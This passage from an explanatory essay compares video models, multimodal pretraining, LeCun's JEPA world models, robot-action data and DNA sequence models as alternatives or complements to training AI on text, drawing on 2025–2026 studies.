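*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) makes the most direct comparison, between a video model, CogVideoX1.5-5B, and a language model of similar size, Qwen3-4B. The researchers froze both models and trained a small set of additional weights in each on the same problems. The language model received each problem as text listing the contents of a grid. The video model received it as a short clip that showed the question in the first half and the answer in the second. Its text input was always the same neutral placeholder, so it received no description of the task in words.

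One test was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees two to five examples of a change to a colored grid, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Another was to draw the shortest route between two points.

| Test | Video model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, two attempts | 16.75% | 8.00% |
| ARC-AGI, one attempt | 12.50% | 6.75% |
| Connected route, 100 training examples | 87% | 20.5% |
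| Connected route, 3,000 training examples | 99% | 79.5% |

*Results from Acuaviva and colleagues.*

With 100 examples, the video model was better at drawing routes than the language model was with 3,000. It also did better at Connect 4, a Japanese number puzzle called Hitori and two versions of Sudoku, and it adapted faster from small mazes to large ones. The two models were about equal on simple one-dimensional cellular automata, but the video model needed far fewer examples on most of the two-dimensional ones.

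The format favors the video model. In a picture, a cell is next to the cell below it. In a list, the two are a whole row apart, and the language model has to work out that they touch. Acuaviva and colleagues chose this setup so that each model could work in its usual medium, but grids and mazes are visual problems. The results show that training on video teaches a model useful things about space that a language model of the same size lacks, but not that the video model would be any good at law or chemistry. On ARC-AGI, some commercial language models beat the video model and others didn't. With a single attempt, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 21%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 8%.

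The language model won at only one of the five games, chess, where the task was to find a move that gives immediate checkmate. Acuaviva and colleagues think this is because people have written so much about chess. That would follow from Levine's argument. The board is as visual as a Sudoku grid, but a language model can learn from centuries of recorded games and commentary, while a video model has probably seen little that explains why one move is better than another.

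### Judging video by the three conditions

Predicting video is hard enough in principle, for the reason the lecture example gives, but the task developers use is much easier. Veo 3's clips last eight seconds. Predicting eight seconds well mostly requires knowing how things look and move, and what happens in a silent clip that short rarely depends on anyone's long-term plans. If a clip begins forty minutes into a lecture, even an excellent predictor lacks the context to follow the argument. Longer clips with sound would make the task harder, but also more expensive.

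Video comes closer to meeting the data condition than any other alternative so far. Unlike self-play, it shows the real world, and unlike verifiable rewards, it doesn't depend on someone setting problems. People will also keep recording more of it. But we don't know how much of it is useful. A thousand hours of traffic camera footage probably teach a model little more than the first ten, and if the abilities of today's models depend on captions, the amount of well-described video matters more than the total.

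The case for video is weakest on the scaling condition. The jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 was large, and in-context learning has appeared in two models developed independently by different companies, so there is no sign that progress has stopped. But by late 2026, systems that had started from text were settling famous open problems in mathematics, while researchers were still testing video models on hedge mazes nine cells wide. Video models are also expensive to use. At the price Hochlehnert and colleagues quote for Omni 1.1, $9.64 per minute of video, ten eight-second attempts at one maze cost about $13.

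Some of this gap may exist because companies have mostly built video models to make attractive videos. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has been pretrained but hasn't gone through the later stages of training, and they expect similar further training to help. That training would improve what the model can do with its knowledge of space and motion. It wouldn't remove the problem Levine describes, which is that a model learning from pixels is trained mostly to predict things nobody would bother to write down.

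## Training on text and images together

Veo 3, Gemini Omni and the other video models all learned partly from language, so we can't tell from their results what each kind of data contributed. Researchers can find out by training a network from scratch, controlling how much text and how many images it learns from, and measuring which data improves which skill. Several teams did this in 2026, and their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether language is special.

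### Raw video and captions

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images and video frames. They are the researchers at Meta and New York University who compared text to the shadows in Plato's cave. The total loss was the text loss plus three times the image loss. The network had 2.3 billion parameters and used 1.5 billion of them for each token.

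Researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text alone, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual material. The model trained on text and raw video, with no captions or transcripts, predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model. It was slightly worse on an in-house collection of writing that was less like the training text.

The model trained on text and captioned images predicted text worse than the models trained on any other mixture. Since raw video had caused no such problem, Tong and colleagues suspected the captions, which read differently from ordinary web pages. They measured how much three sets of captions differed from the web text, on a scale where zero means no difference on average. Captions from the web scored 0.196, those from a photo library 0.215, and those rewritten by an AI model 0.286. Text prediction was worse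 with the photo library and rewritten captions than with the web captions, but three sets are too few to establish a pattern.

So video didn't interfere with learning to predict text, but it hardly helped either, even though the model with video trained on twice as many tokens.

Training on text affected image performance more than training on images affected text performance. In smaller runs with up to 100 billion tokens each of text and image data, adding text to a fixed amount of image data made the models better at removing noise from images and at generating images that matched the prompt.

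In one test, however, adding video helped more than adding text. The model saw four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command, and had to predict the next view. Training on 50 billion tokens of this navigation data and 50 billion tokens of raw video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Using captioned images or plain text instead of video also beat navigation data alone, but by less.

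### Which data helps which skill

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (August 2026), from Meta and the University of Oxford, separated learning to predict a caption from its image, which the researchers call visual understanding, from learning to generate an image from its caption. The researchers fixed one kind of training at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another.

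| Fixed at 50 billion tokens | Added | Effect on the fixed skill |
|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | Text | Better on all four groups of visual tests |
| Image generation | Text | Better |
| Text | Image understanding | Slightly worse |
| Image generation | Image understanding | Better |
| Text or image understanding | Image generation | No clear change |

*Results from Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining.*

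The researchers explain the slight harm to language in the same way as Tong and colleagues, by the difference between captions and ordinary text.

Adding 200 billion tokens of text also makes training five times longer, so this experiment doesn't show that text is a better use of computation than more images. A second experiment tests this by training every model on 1 trillion tokens in total and changing only the proportions.

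| Share of text | Share of image data | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Questions about images, % | Following image prompts, 0 to 1 | Image loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 19.27 | 32.7 | 0.148 | 0.298 |
| 30% | 70% | 16.73 | 35.0 | 0.183 | 0.283 |
| 50% | 50% | 15.98 | 37.0 | 0.219 | 0.280 |
| 70% | 30% | 15.68 | 38.1 | 0.219 | 0.300 |
| 90% | 10% | 15.48 | 35.8 | 0.204 | 0.289 |

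*Half of the image data in each row was for understanding and half for generation. Results from Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining.*

Replacing two-thirds of the image data with text made the model better at answering questions about images. Even the model with 10% image data did better than the one with 90%. But the image loss, which measures how well the model predicts images, showed no trend. Text mostly improved the visual skills that involve words.

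Another result from the same study weakens the case that text teaches a model about the visual world. When the researchers replaced the web text with meaningless text, in which each word was a single letter repeated a few times, image loss fell by more than it had with real web text. Repeated letters contain no information about what things look like, so at least some of the benefit to image prediction must have another cause. Similarly, learning to generate plain colored backgrounds improved text prediction, lowering perplexity by 0.21, while learning from photographs raised perplexity by 0.08 and learning from video raised it by 0.05.

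The researchers conclude that an easy second task helps the first, while a hard one competes with it for the network's capacity. They don't establish why an easy task helps. The small harm from video differs from the March result, but these runs used a tenth as much text and both effects are tiny.

To see which concepts carry over, the researchers generated scenes of simple colored objects and removed one concept at a time from part of the training data. For example, a model might read descriptions of yellow objects and answer questions about them, but never practice drawing one. When asked to draw something yellow, it did no better than a model that had never encountered yellow. The same was true of shapes. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects carried over to some extent, so a model could sometimes draw an arrangement it had only learned to describe.

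Learning to draw a concept gave models almost no immediate ability to answer questions about it, except a little for counting, but it did make later learning faster. When the researchers restored the missing colors and shapes to the question data, models that had already learned to draw them averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher during retraining than models that hadn't. Image generation may therefore have a useful effect that the standard tests don't detect, even though the first table lists "no clear change" for it.

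### How much data images need

Tong and colleagues also fitted scaling laws for text and images separately. At each of several computing budgets, they trained models of different sizes, with the smaller models seeing more tokens, and found the size that gave the lowest loss. If N is the best number of parameters, D the best number of tokens and C the computation, then N grows as C^a and D as C^b, where a + b = 1. They found

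- for text, a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, close to Chinchilla's equal split;
- for images, a = 0.37 and b = 0.63.

With ten times the computation, the best amount of text is 3.4 times as large, and the best amount of image data is 4.3 times as large.

This becomes a problem when one model has to learn both text and images, because it can have only one size. If the best model size N grows with computation C as C^a, and the best amount of data grows as C^b, then the best amount of data for a model of size N grows as N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 for text and 0.63/0.37 = 1.70 for images, so the ratio of image data to text data that the model needs grows as N^0.57. That ratio increases by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14, from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by 1,000^0.57, or about 51, from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

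Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs equal amounts of text and image data, and one with 1 trillion needs 20 trillion tokens of text. The larger model would then need about 1,000 trillion image tokens. At the study's rate of 256 tokens per frame and one frame per second, that is more than 120,000 years of video. Training on it would take about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 12 times as many as training Grok 4 took. A developer who couldn't afford this would have to give the model too few images for its size, or make it smaller than is best for text.

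But the 51-fold figure is very sensitive to the fit. If the exponent for image data were 0.61 instead of 0.63, the relative need would grow only 20-fold by 1 trillion parameters, and with an exponent of 0.65 it would grow about 150-fold. The study's comparisons also stopped at around 10²¹ operations, about 1/100,000 of the number needed to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

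Sparse models reduce the problem. They contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so a developer can add parameters without increasing the computation per token. Tong and colleagues found data exponents of 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images in sparse models. By the same calculation, the relative need for image data grows about 5-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion active parameters, and about 10-fold by 1 trillion. They also found that more of a trained sparse model's experts specialized in text than in images, which fits the finding that text benefits more from extra parameters.

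*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, a July study by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, gives a partial check. Their models were also sparse, with between 71 million and 3 billion active parameters, but the data exponent for text was only about 0.35, so ten times the computation calls for 2.2 times as much text, compared with 3.9 times for the sparse models in the March study. For data that combined images and text, the exponent was between 0.31 and 0.38, depending on the mixture. That range is based on how well the models predict the words that accompany images, not the images themselves, so it can't be used to check the March exponent for images. The text exponents should be more comparable, and they differ by far more than the gap between text and images that Tong and colleagues found. The 14-fold and 51-fold figures describe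 only one experimental setup until another team measures the image exponent.

### Replacing the images with blanks

The July study's results are closer to the others' on whether images harm language. Every run used 250 billion tokens of text, and adding up to 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text barely changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks.

To match a text-only model's loss on ordinary text, a developer would need about 5% more computation in total if the extra data were a tenth the size of the text, and 17% more if it were three-tenths. If the extra data had been useless for predicting text, the developer would have needed 10% and 30% more, so the extra data must have partly substituted for ordinary text.

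A follow-up from October, *More Than Seeing* by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), suggests that the images did not cause the partial saving found in July. The researchers trained models in pairs on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received meaningless filler of the same length. At equal size and computation, their losses on ordinary text never differed by more than 0.13%, and the average difference was close to zero. The saving therefore probably came from the text that accompanied the images.

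The images helped the models predict the accompanying words, and they helped more as the computing budget grew. Without images, the loss on those words was 3.4% higher at the smallest budget and 8.1% higher at the largest, which was 24 times as large.

On 15 tests of spatial reasoning that used only words, such as following directions through a maze, the largest model scored 44.3% if it had trained with images and 39.9% if it had trained with filler. In one test, the model had to write out the moves for building a tower of blocks, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The model trained with images succeeded 27.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the model trained with filler. Images helped most consistently on tests that required tracking positions or planning a series of moves, and much less on geometry and everyday physics.

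These results come from one training run per model, and the advantage was only about 1.2 percentage points at the next two model sizes down, so its true magnitude is uncertain. The July study had also found an advantage in text-only spatial reasoning, which grew with model size, but its models trained with images had also been trained on more text. Extra text cannot explain the advantage in the October comparison.

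It also shows how training on images could improve a model's language skills without noticeably changing its text loss. Predicting web text rarely requires keeping track of a stack of blocks, just as it rarely requires solving the murder in a detective novel, so getting better at it barely changes the average loss.

### How far the asymmetry goes

In most of these experiments, text improved visual skills more than images improved language. Levine's argument roughly predicts this, since people have already picked out the useful ideas and written them down. The result also supports most developers' practice of making text the largest part of the training data.

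But the tests favor text. Questions about photographs are asked and answered in words, so a model with poor English will do badly however well it has processed the photograph. Text benchmarks don't require a model to see anything. Some of the asymmetry would therefore appear even if models learned as much about the world from images as from text. The navigation test depends much less on language, and raw video was the most useful addition for that test.

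Another concern is that language may have influenced the image data before the experiments began. By default, the March and August studies passed every image through SigLIP 2, a vision encoder (a network that converts images into a form the main model can use). SigLIP 2 had already learned from billions of captioned images, so even the "raw" video reached the model through a network trained partly on language.

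Two results suggest that the encoder doesn't explain the asymmetry. The August researchers found the same pattern of transfer when they gave their models raw pixels instead. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) found that an encoder trained from scratch along with the main model performed as well as encoders trained beforehand, when the total computation was equal. A separately trained encoder is evidently unnecessary, but the new encoder learned from captions too, written by another AI model, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn about images without any language.

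Without an encoder, however, small models may learn very little from images. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters directly on pixels. One model's loss on text about scanned documents fell by 0.83 nats during training, but replacing the documents with plain gray images never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning the language of the questions and answers.

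This is a reason for caution about the July and October results, since those models had no separate encoder either. Images may have had so little effect on ordinary text because the models were still poor at interpreting images. Larger public models without encoders, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, get about ten times as much information from a document's layout as Ge and colleagues' models did, so images could also affect language more at that scale.

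The timing of the images also matters. Brown and colleagues kept the number of images fixed but trained the model on text alone for the first quarter to three-quarters of the run, which clearly lowered its scores on questions about images. In the August study's largest comparison, a sparse model with 13.5 billion parameters scored 41.4% on such questions when it saw images from the start and 40.7% when it saw them only in the last 40% of training. Its text scores were also about a point higher with the early start. Training on images before text, which is closer to how children learn, didn't beat training on both together.

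Even that model is tiny by 2026 standards, with only 1.5 billion parameters active at a time. The August researchers suggest that a much larger model might generate images to simulate physical situations, and that this could help it reason in ways their experiments didn't detect. They also worked mostly with still images. The March study included video, but at one frame per second, which misses most of a fast event such as a glass falling off a table.

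In the March study, 520 billion tokens of raw video replaced almost none of the training text, which matters to developers who are running out of text.

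## Predicting abstract states and learning from robots

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees that most of the effort spent predicting pixels is wasted. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika, he says he worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the same idea turned out to work much better on text. He had hoped that a system trained to predict video would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently.

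LeCun's explanation is that a language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to assign one to every possible video frame. The noise-removing models avoid this problem because they can produce plausible clips without calculating how likely each one is, but they still have to fill in every detail. LeCun wants models to predict a compressed description of what comes next that leaves out whatever can't be predicted. He compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Anyone who knows a gas's volume, temperature and quantity can work out its pressure, without knowing where any single molecule is or how fast it is moving.

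### Two encoders and a predictor

LeCun's design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to describe its input. V-JEPA, the version Meta developed for video, learns as follows:

1. The training program divides a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into embeddings.
3. A predictor receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the hidden blocks' embeddings.
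4. A second encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target embeddings.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the average difference between the estimates and the targets.

Suppose a ball rolls past a tree, and one number in the embedding comes to represent the ball's position. If the predictor estimates 5.0 and the second encoder gives 5.2, the error is 0.2. The embedding doesn't need a number for each leaf, and including the leaves would increase the loss because the predictor would keep getting them wrong.

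However, the encoders can reduce the loss further by leaving out the ball as well. If both encoders output zero for every clip, the predictor can also output zero and never make an error, but the network has learned nothing, a failure called collapse.

V-JEPA's remedy is to leave the second encoder out of the training in step 5 and set its parameters to a slowly updated average of the first encoder's. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, say that researchers have only a limited understanding of why. Another remedy is to use a fixed encoder that has already been trained in some other way, though the model then can't represent anything that encoder ignores.

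LeWorldModel uses a third remedy, which penalizes embeddings for being too alike. It measures a batch of embeddings along 1,024 random directions and adds a penalty wherever the values don't form a bell curve of a standard width. If all the embeddings are identical, their values have no spread in any direction, so the penalty is large. The method has one important setting to tune, compared with six in the only earlier method that trained everything together from pixels. The model has just 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

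Preventing collapse doesn't guarantee that the embeddings contain what we care about, which matters for the difficulty condition. In text prediction, the next token is fixed before the model sees it, so a model with a low loss has predicted the actual text. A JEPA's targets come from its encoder, so its loss may be low only because the encoder kept what is easy to predict. For example, the encoder could record how a lecturer's hands move and discard the argument. LeCun wants the embedding to keep as much information as possible while staying predictable, but we can only find out what it kept by testing the model on other tasks.

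### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun often argues for learning from the senses by comparing a child with a chatbot. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he told a Paris conference in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In talks since 2024, he has given figures roughly like these:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

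The figure of 2 million bytes per second assumes one byte per second for each fiber in the two optic nerves. At four bytes per token, the 18 trillion tokens that suit a training budget of 10²⁶ operations contain about 0.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The 41 trillion tokens estimated for Grok 4 contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this count, the child and the language model have received about the same amount of data.

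An earlier version of LeCun's calculation assumed that each fiber carries ten bytes per second, which gives the child far more data than the language model. But the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web come to 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than the child's total in either version.

Raw bytes are a poor measure. A child who spends an hour looking at the bedroom ceiling receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of 18,000 short novels. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, which shows that the bytes from the optic nerves aren't essential. It doesn't show that a mind can do without the senses, because these children still have touch and hearing.

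Meta's V-JEPA 2 is another reason for doubt. Its training data contains more than 1 million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is far less capable than the child. The child must have some other advantage, such as a better way of learning, what evolution supplied, or the ability to act. LeCun himself describes babies of about eight months who throw one toy after another off a highchair and watch them fall, which is a kind of experiment that a system that only watches video can't run.

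### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on a large amount of video without captions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from Droid, a public dataset. The predictor takes the current frame's embedding and a proposed arm movement, and estimates the next frame's embedding.

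The researchers set the robot a task by giving it a photograph of the goal. The system used the predictor to test 800 possible movements and compared each predicted embedding with that of the photograph. It then drew new candidates similar to the best ones, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm made the best movement, and the process started again from a new camera image. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds.

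The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the robot data, using objects it hadn't seen. They compared it with Octo, a model first trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements and then trained on all of Droid.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
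| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 10% | 65% |

*Success rates averaged over the two laboratories, from Assran and colleagues.*

Each rate comes from about 20 attempts, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. On most tasks, the advantage over Octo is still too large to be luck. The researchers also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's pixel-generating video model, to control the arm in the same way. It took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up an object and put it down in the right place. This supports LeCun's view that leaving out the pixels makes planning easier.

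The planning was very limited, though. In the comparison with Cosmos, the system searched only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people had already broken the job into steps by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. They had also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

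The evidence on scaling is mixed. Using 11 times as many videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, and tripling the size of the encoder raised it by another 1.5. With longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips, the total gain was 4.0 points, to 88.2%. The scores had little room to rise, but these gains are still much weaker evidence for scaling than the scaling laws for text, which held over many orders of magnitude.

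V-JEPA 2's results were more encouraging on a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later. Increasing its encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters raised the score from 32.7 to 38.0. The previous best, 27.6, came from a system built on a language model with up to 7 billion parameters. However, V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead, and general capability requires predicting much more than a second ahead.

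### AMI Labs and later results

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. It has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company's own *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) repeats LeCun's argument that AMI Labs should predict abstract representations because much of the data from real sensors is unpredictable. But the company has said little about what it will make. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that even the partners and suppliers of companies in this field sometimes don't know those companies' plans.

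The published research is a better guide. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for three of its authors, including LeCun. It applies LeWorldModel's bell-curve penalty to ordinary video, which removes the need for the second encoder and the predictor. The remaining encoder learns to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same clip. It matched or beat V-JEPA 2 on the same data with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation.

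Discarding 95% of each clip at random reduced the compute needed for training and raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, from 33.9% to 47.6%. The original V-JEPA 2, which had trained on much more data, reached 84.6%. If discarding most of each clip saves as much compute at that scale, it would help a great deal with the scaling condition.

In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence for training on video before training on actions. They kept a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained a predictor on Droid videos and written instructions, without labels for the robot's movements. They then trained the predictor together with a new network that controls a robot. This raised the success rate from 45% to 80% on two tasks that required a real robot to coordinate both arms.

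In a simulated test with altered conditions, the same preparation raised the success rate from 79.3% to 91.5%. Training longer on the original demonstrations raised it only to 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that V-JEPA's embeddings worked better than those from the other kinds of visual training they tested, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The system still used a pretrained language model to encode the instructions.

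Watching people can teach a robot something that its own demonstrations leave out. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that two of Physical Intelligence's models, π0 and π0.5, didn't try again after failing to grasp an object, because their training data showed no second attempts. The VLA-JEPA model also learned from videos of people, who often fumble and try again, and it learned to retry too. But it succeeded in only about half of ten attempts to pick up a banana, no better than π0.5.

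LeCun has also applied the argument to text. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a 109-million-parameter JEPA on text alone, then checked whether the texts it treated as similar described images that a vision model treated as similar. The JEPA's similarities matched the vision model's more closely than those of any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. It also needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same level of agreement.

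The result suggests that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn which things are similar. But recognizing that a description of a spaniel is similar to one of a terrier takes far less ability than writing a proof. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to language models with 284 billion parameters and uses a separate text decoder or a language model to turn a JEPA's embeddings into words.

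### Robot action as a training task

Most robot models learn by imitation. They receive camera images and usually an instruction, and predict the movements a person made in that situation. This is a lot like predicting the next token, except that people have never had a reason to record their movements and put them online.

Developers therefore have to pay for the data. Usually somebody operates a robot by remote control while a computer records the images and the commands. Some developers instead record people using handheld grippers, or just film people doing tasks by hand. Transformer describes start-ups that pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. These videos cost less than robot recordings but don't include the commands a robot would need.

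Robot datasets have grown quickly. Droid, one of the largest public collections, has about 350 hours of data, which 50 people collected over a year. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours in 2024. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

Even 270,000 hours of robot data is small next to text. V-JEPA 2's robot data records four movements per second, each described by seven numbers. At that rate, 270,000 hours contain about 27 billion numbers, while a language model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses 18 trillion tokens. Recording movements more often would produce more numbers, but many of the extra ones would add little information because a hand hardly changes direction in a hundredth of a second.

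Generalist AI also announced that GEN-0's error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as pretraining data grew, as the loss does for text. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. This is the best evidence that predicting robot actions could meet the scaling condition, at least for physical skills.

But a model that predicts a robot's movements well on average may still fail at the task. Most of a recording shows the arm moving smoothly through empty space, and the grasp may take only a fraction of a second. Predicting the grasp correctly may therefore hardly change the average error, as with predicting the murderer's name in a detective novel.

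Physical Intelligence has found that the variety of places in a robot's training data matters. In 2025, it trained π0.5 on data from different numbers of homes and tested it in homes it hadn't seen. With about 100 homes in the training data, the model did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes. Variety is harder to get than extra hours in one laboratory, because somebody has to take a robot to each new home.

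π0 and π0.5 both begin from a model pretrained on images and text from the web, which helps them understand instructions and recognize objects that no robot has handled. Adding V-JEPA 2's embeddings to this kind of model also helps. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports success rates about seven percentage points higher on two simulated tests. The V-JEPA 2 robot system, by contrast, begins from video alone and has no language model, but people have to show it what they want in photographs.

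These results make robot action a useful addition to pretraining on text or video, but not yet an alternative. Whether it could meet the difficulty condition depends on the tasks in the data. A robot could fold laundry perfectly without knowing any law or chemistry. Predicting everything people do with their hands would require that knowledge, since it includes typing legal opinions and running experiments, but much of the training would then amount to predicting text.

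### Physical skill and intellectual work

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a far more powerful GPT trained on text would never learn this. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. This fits Levine's argument that a text predictor can learn what people take for granted when they write.

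LeCun also told Manyika that language models don't search for solutions, and that generating many answers and choosing the best is a very primitive substitute. He said a model can look brilliant and then fail at something basic because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Both weaknesses are real, but systems whose training began with text have still solved famous open problems in mathematics.

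His stronger reply is that no AI system comes close to humans or animals in understanding the physical world and planning what to do in it. The robot results support this. V-JEPA 2 grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts, and the best 2026 result on the two-armed tasks was 80%. A Florida teenager can apply for a driver's license after 50 hours of supervised practice, as Transformer notes, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation.

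This reply supports the claim that learning from language isn't enough for physical skill. The robotics companies seem to agree, since they spend heavily on recordings of movement even when they start from a model trained on text. But LeCun also claims that language models won't lead to human-level AI. Extending that claim to intellectual work assumes that mathematicians and lawyers depend on a kind of world model that only the senses can supply.

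LeCun argues for such a link on the grounds that all planning means predicting the effects of actions at the right level of abstraction. He imagines a hierarchy of models in which the higher levels leave out more detail and predict further ahead. In principle, the method that plans a robot's grasp could also plan a company's entry into a new market. But the published systems plan a few seconds of movement, while language models already do much work that involves longer plans, though not always reliably.

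General capability covers only intellectual work, so a system could have it and still be unable to pick up a box. Jobs like surgery and experimental chemistry are harder cases, because good judgment in them depends partly on knowing how tissue or glassware behaves when handled. Textbooks describe some of this, and training on images improved a language model's spatial reasoning in the October study by Wu and colleagues. We don't yet know how much of the rest a model can learn without touching anything.

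## Predicting sequences other than human language

Game-playing systems, robots and video models differ from language models in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show whether language models succeed because of language or because of next-token prediction. A cleaner test keeps next-token prediction and changes only the data.

Suppose a developer trains a Transformer to predict the next reading from every weather station in the world. The data is plentiful, grows every minute, and has real structure, such as the fall in pressure before a storm. The model would soon predict better than any person, since hardly anyone can guess the next temperature to a tenth of a degree from columns of numbers. With enough training, it might predict as well as the chaos of the atmosphere allows. But it would still be no help with a contract or a proof. If commuting warms a city slightly on weekdays,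 for example, the model can learn the seven-day temperature cycle without learning anything about jobs or commuters.

Weather records therefore fail the difficulty condition, however good the predictions get. But the model might also learn a skill that isn't specific to weather, such as in-context learning, which would let it work out the patterns in an unfamiliar station's readings from the first few hundred. If models trained on other rich sequences also learn from context, at least part of what language models do doesn't depend on language.

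### In-context learning from DNA

*Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) looked for in-context learning in Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. Evo2 provides cleaner evidence than the video models that learned from examples, because those models had also trained on language. The researchers compared Evo2 models of 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters with five Qwen3 language models of 0.6 to 14 billion. Training the largest model in each family took roughly the same amount of computation, between 2 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

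Each of the 100 tasks was a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits into another, such as flipping every bit or reversing the order. The researchers wrote the bits as two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3. With A for 0 and C for 1, flipping every bit turns ACACCCAA into CACAAACC. With 7 for 0 and 3 for 1, the same rule turns 73733377 into 37377733. The model was given between 1 and 128 solved examples and then had to transform a new string.

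Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. Always giving the most common answer in the examples did much worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have been using the input.

This doesn't show that DNA is better than text for learning from context. Evo2 trains on long sequences of the same few letters, while Qwen3's training text rarely contains long sequences of just two digits. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the researchers used ordinary 0s and 1s, but its training text probably included such problems. Even after 128 examples of copying the input, the largest Evo2 model copied a new string correctly in only five of eight attempts. It was also hardly better overall than the 7-billion-parameter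 version, while Qwen3 kept improving with size.

Evo2's main limitation is that it was trained only on DNA, so it has no information about anything else. If a prompt lists countries with their capitals, a language model can infer the pattern and supply the capital of Mongolia because its training text included facts about Mongolia. A model trained only on DNA might infer that each item has a partner, but it could not get "Ulaanbaatar" from examples of other countries, however many the prompt included. Breslow and colleagues therefore left such tasks out of their main comparison.

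### Artificial sequences before text

DNA comes from the natural world, but other researchers have used sequences that a computer can generate without limit from simple rules. Unlike the synthetic text that language models write, these sequences contain no human knowledge.

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) used cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbors'. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some rules soon make every cell the same or repeat a short cycle. Others produce patterns that look almost random, and a few produce complicated structures that move and collide.

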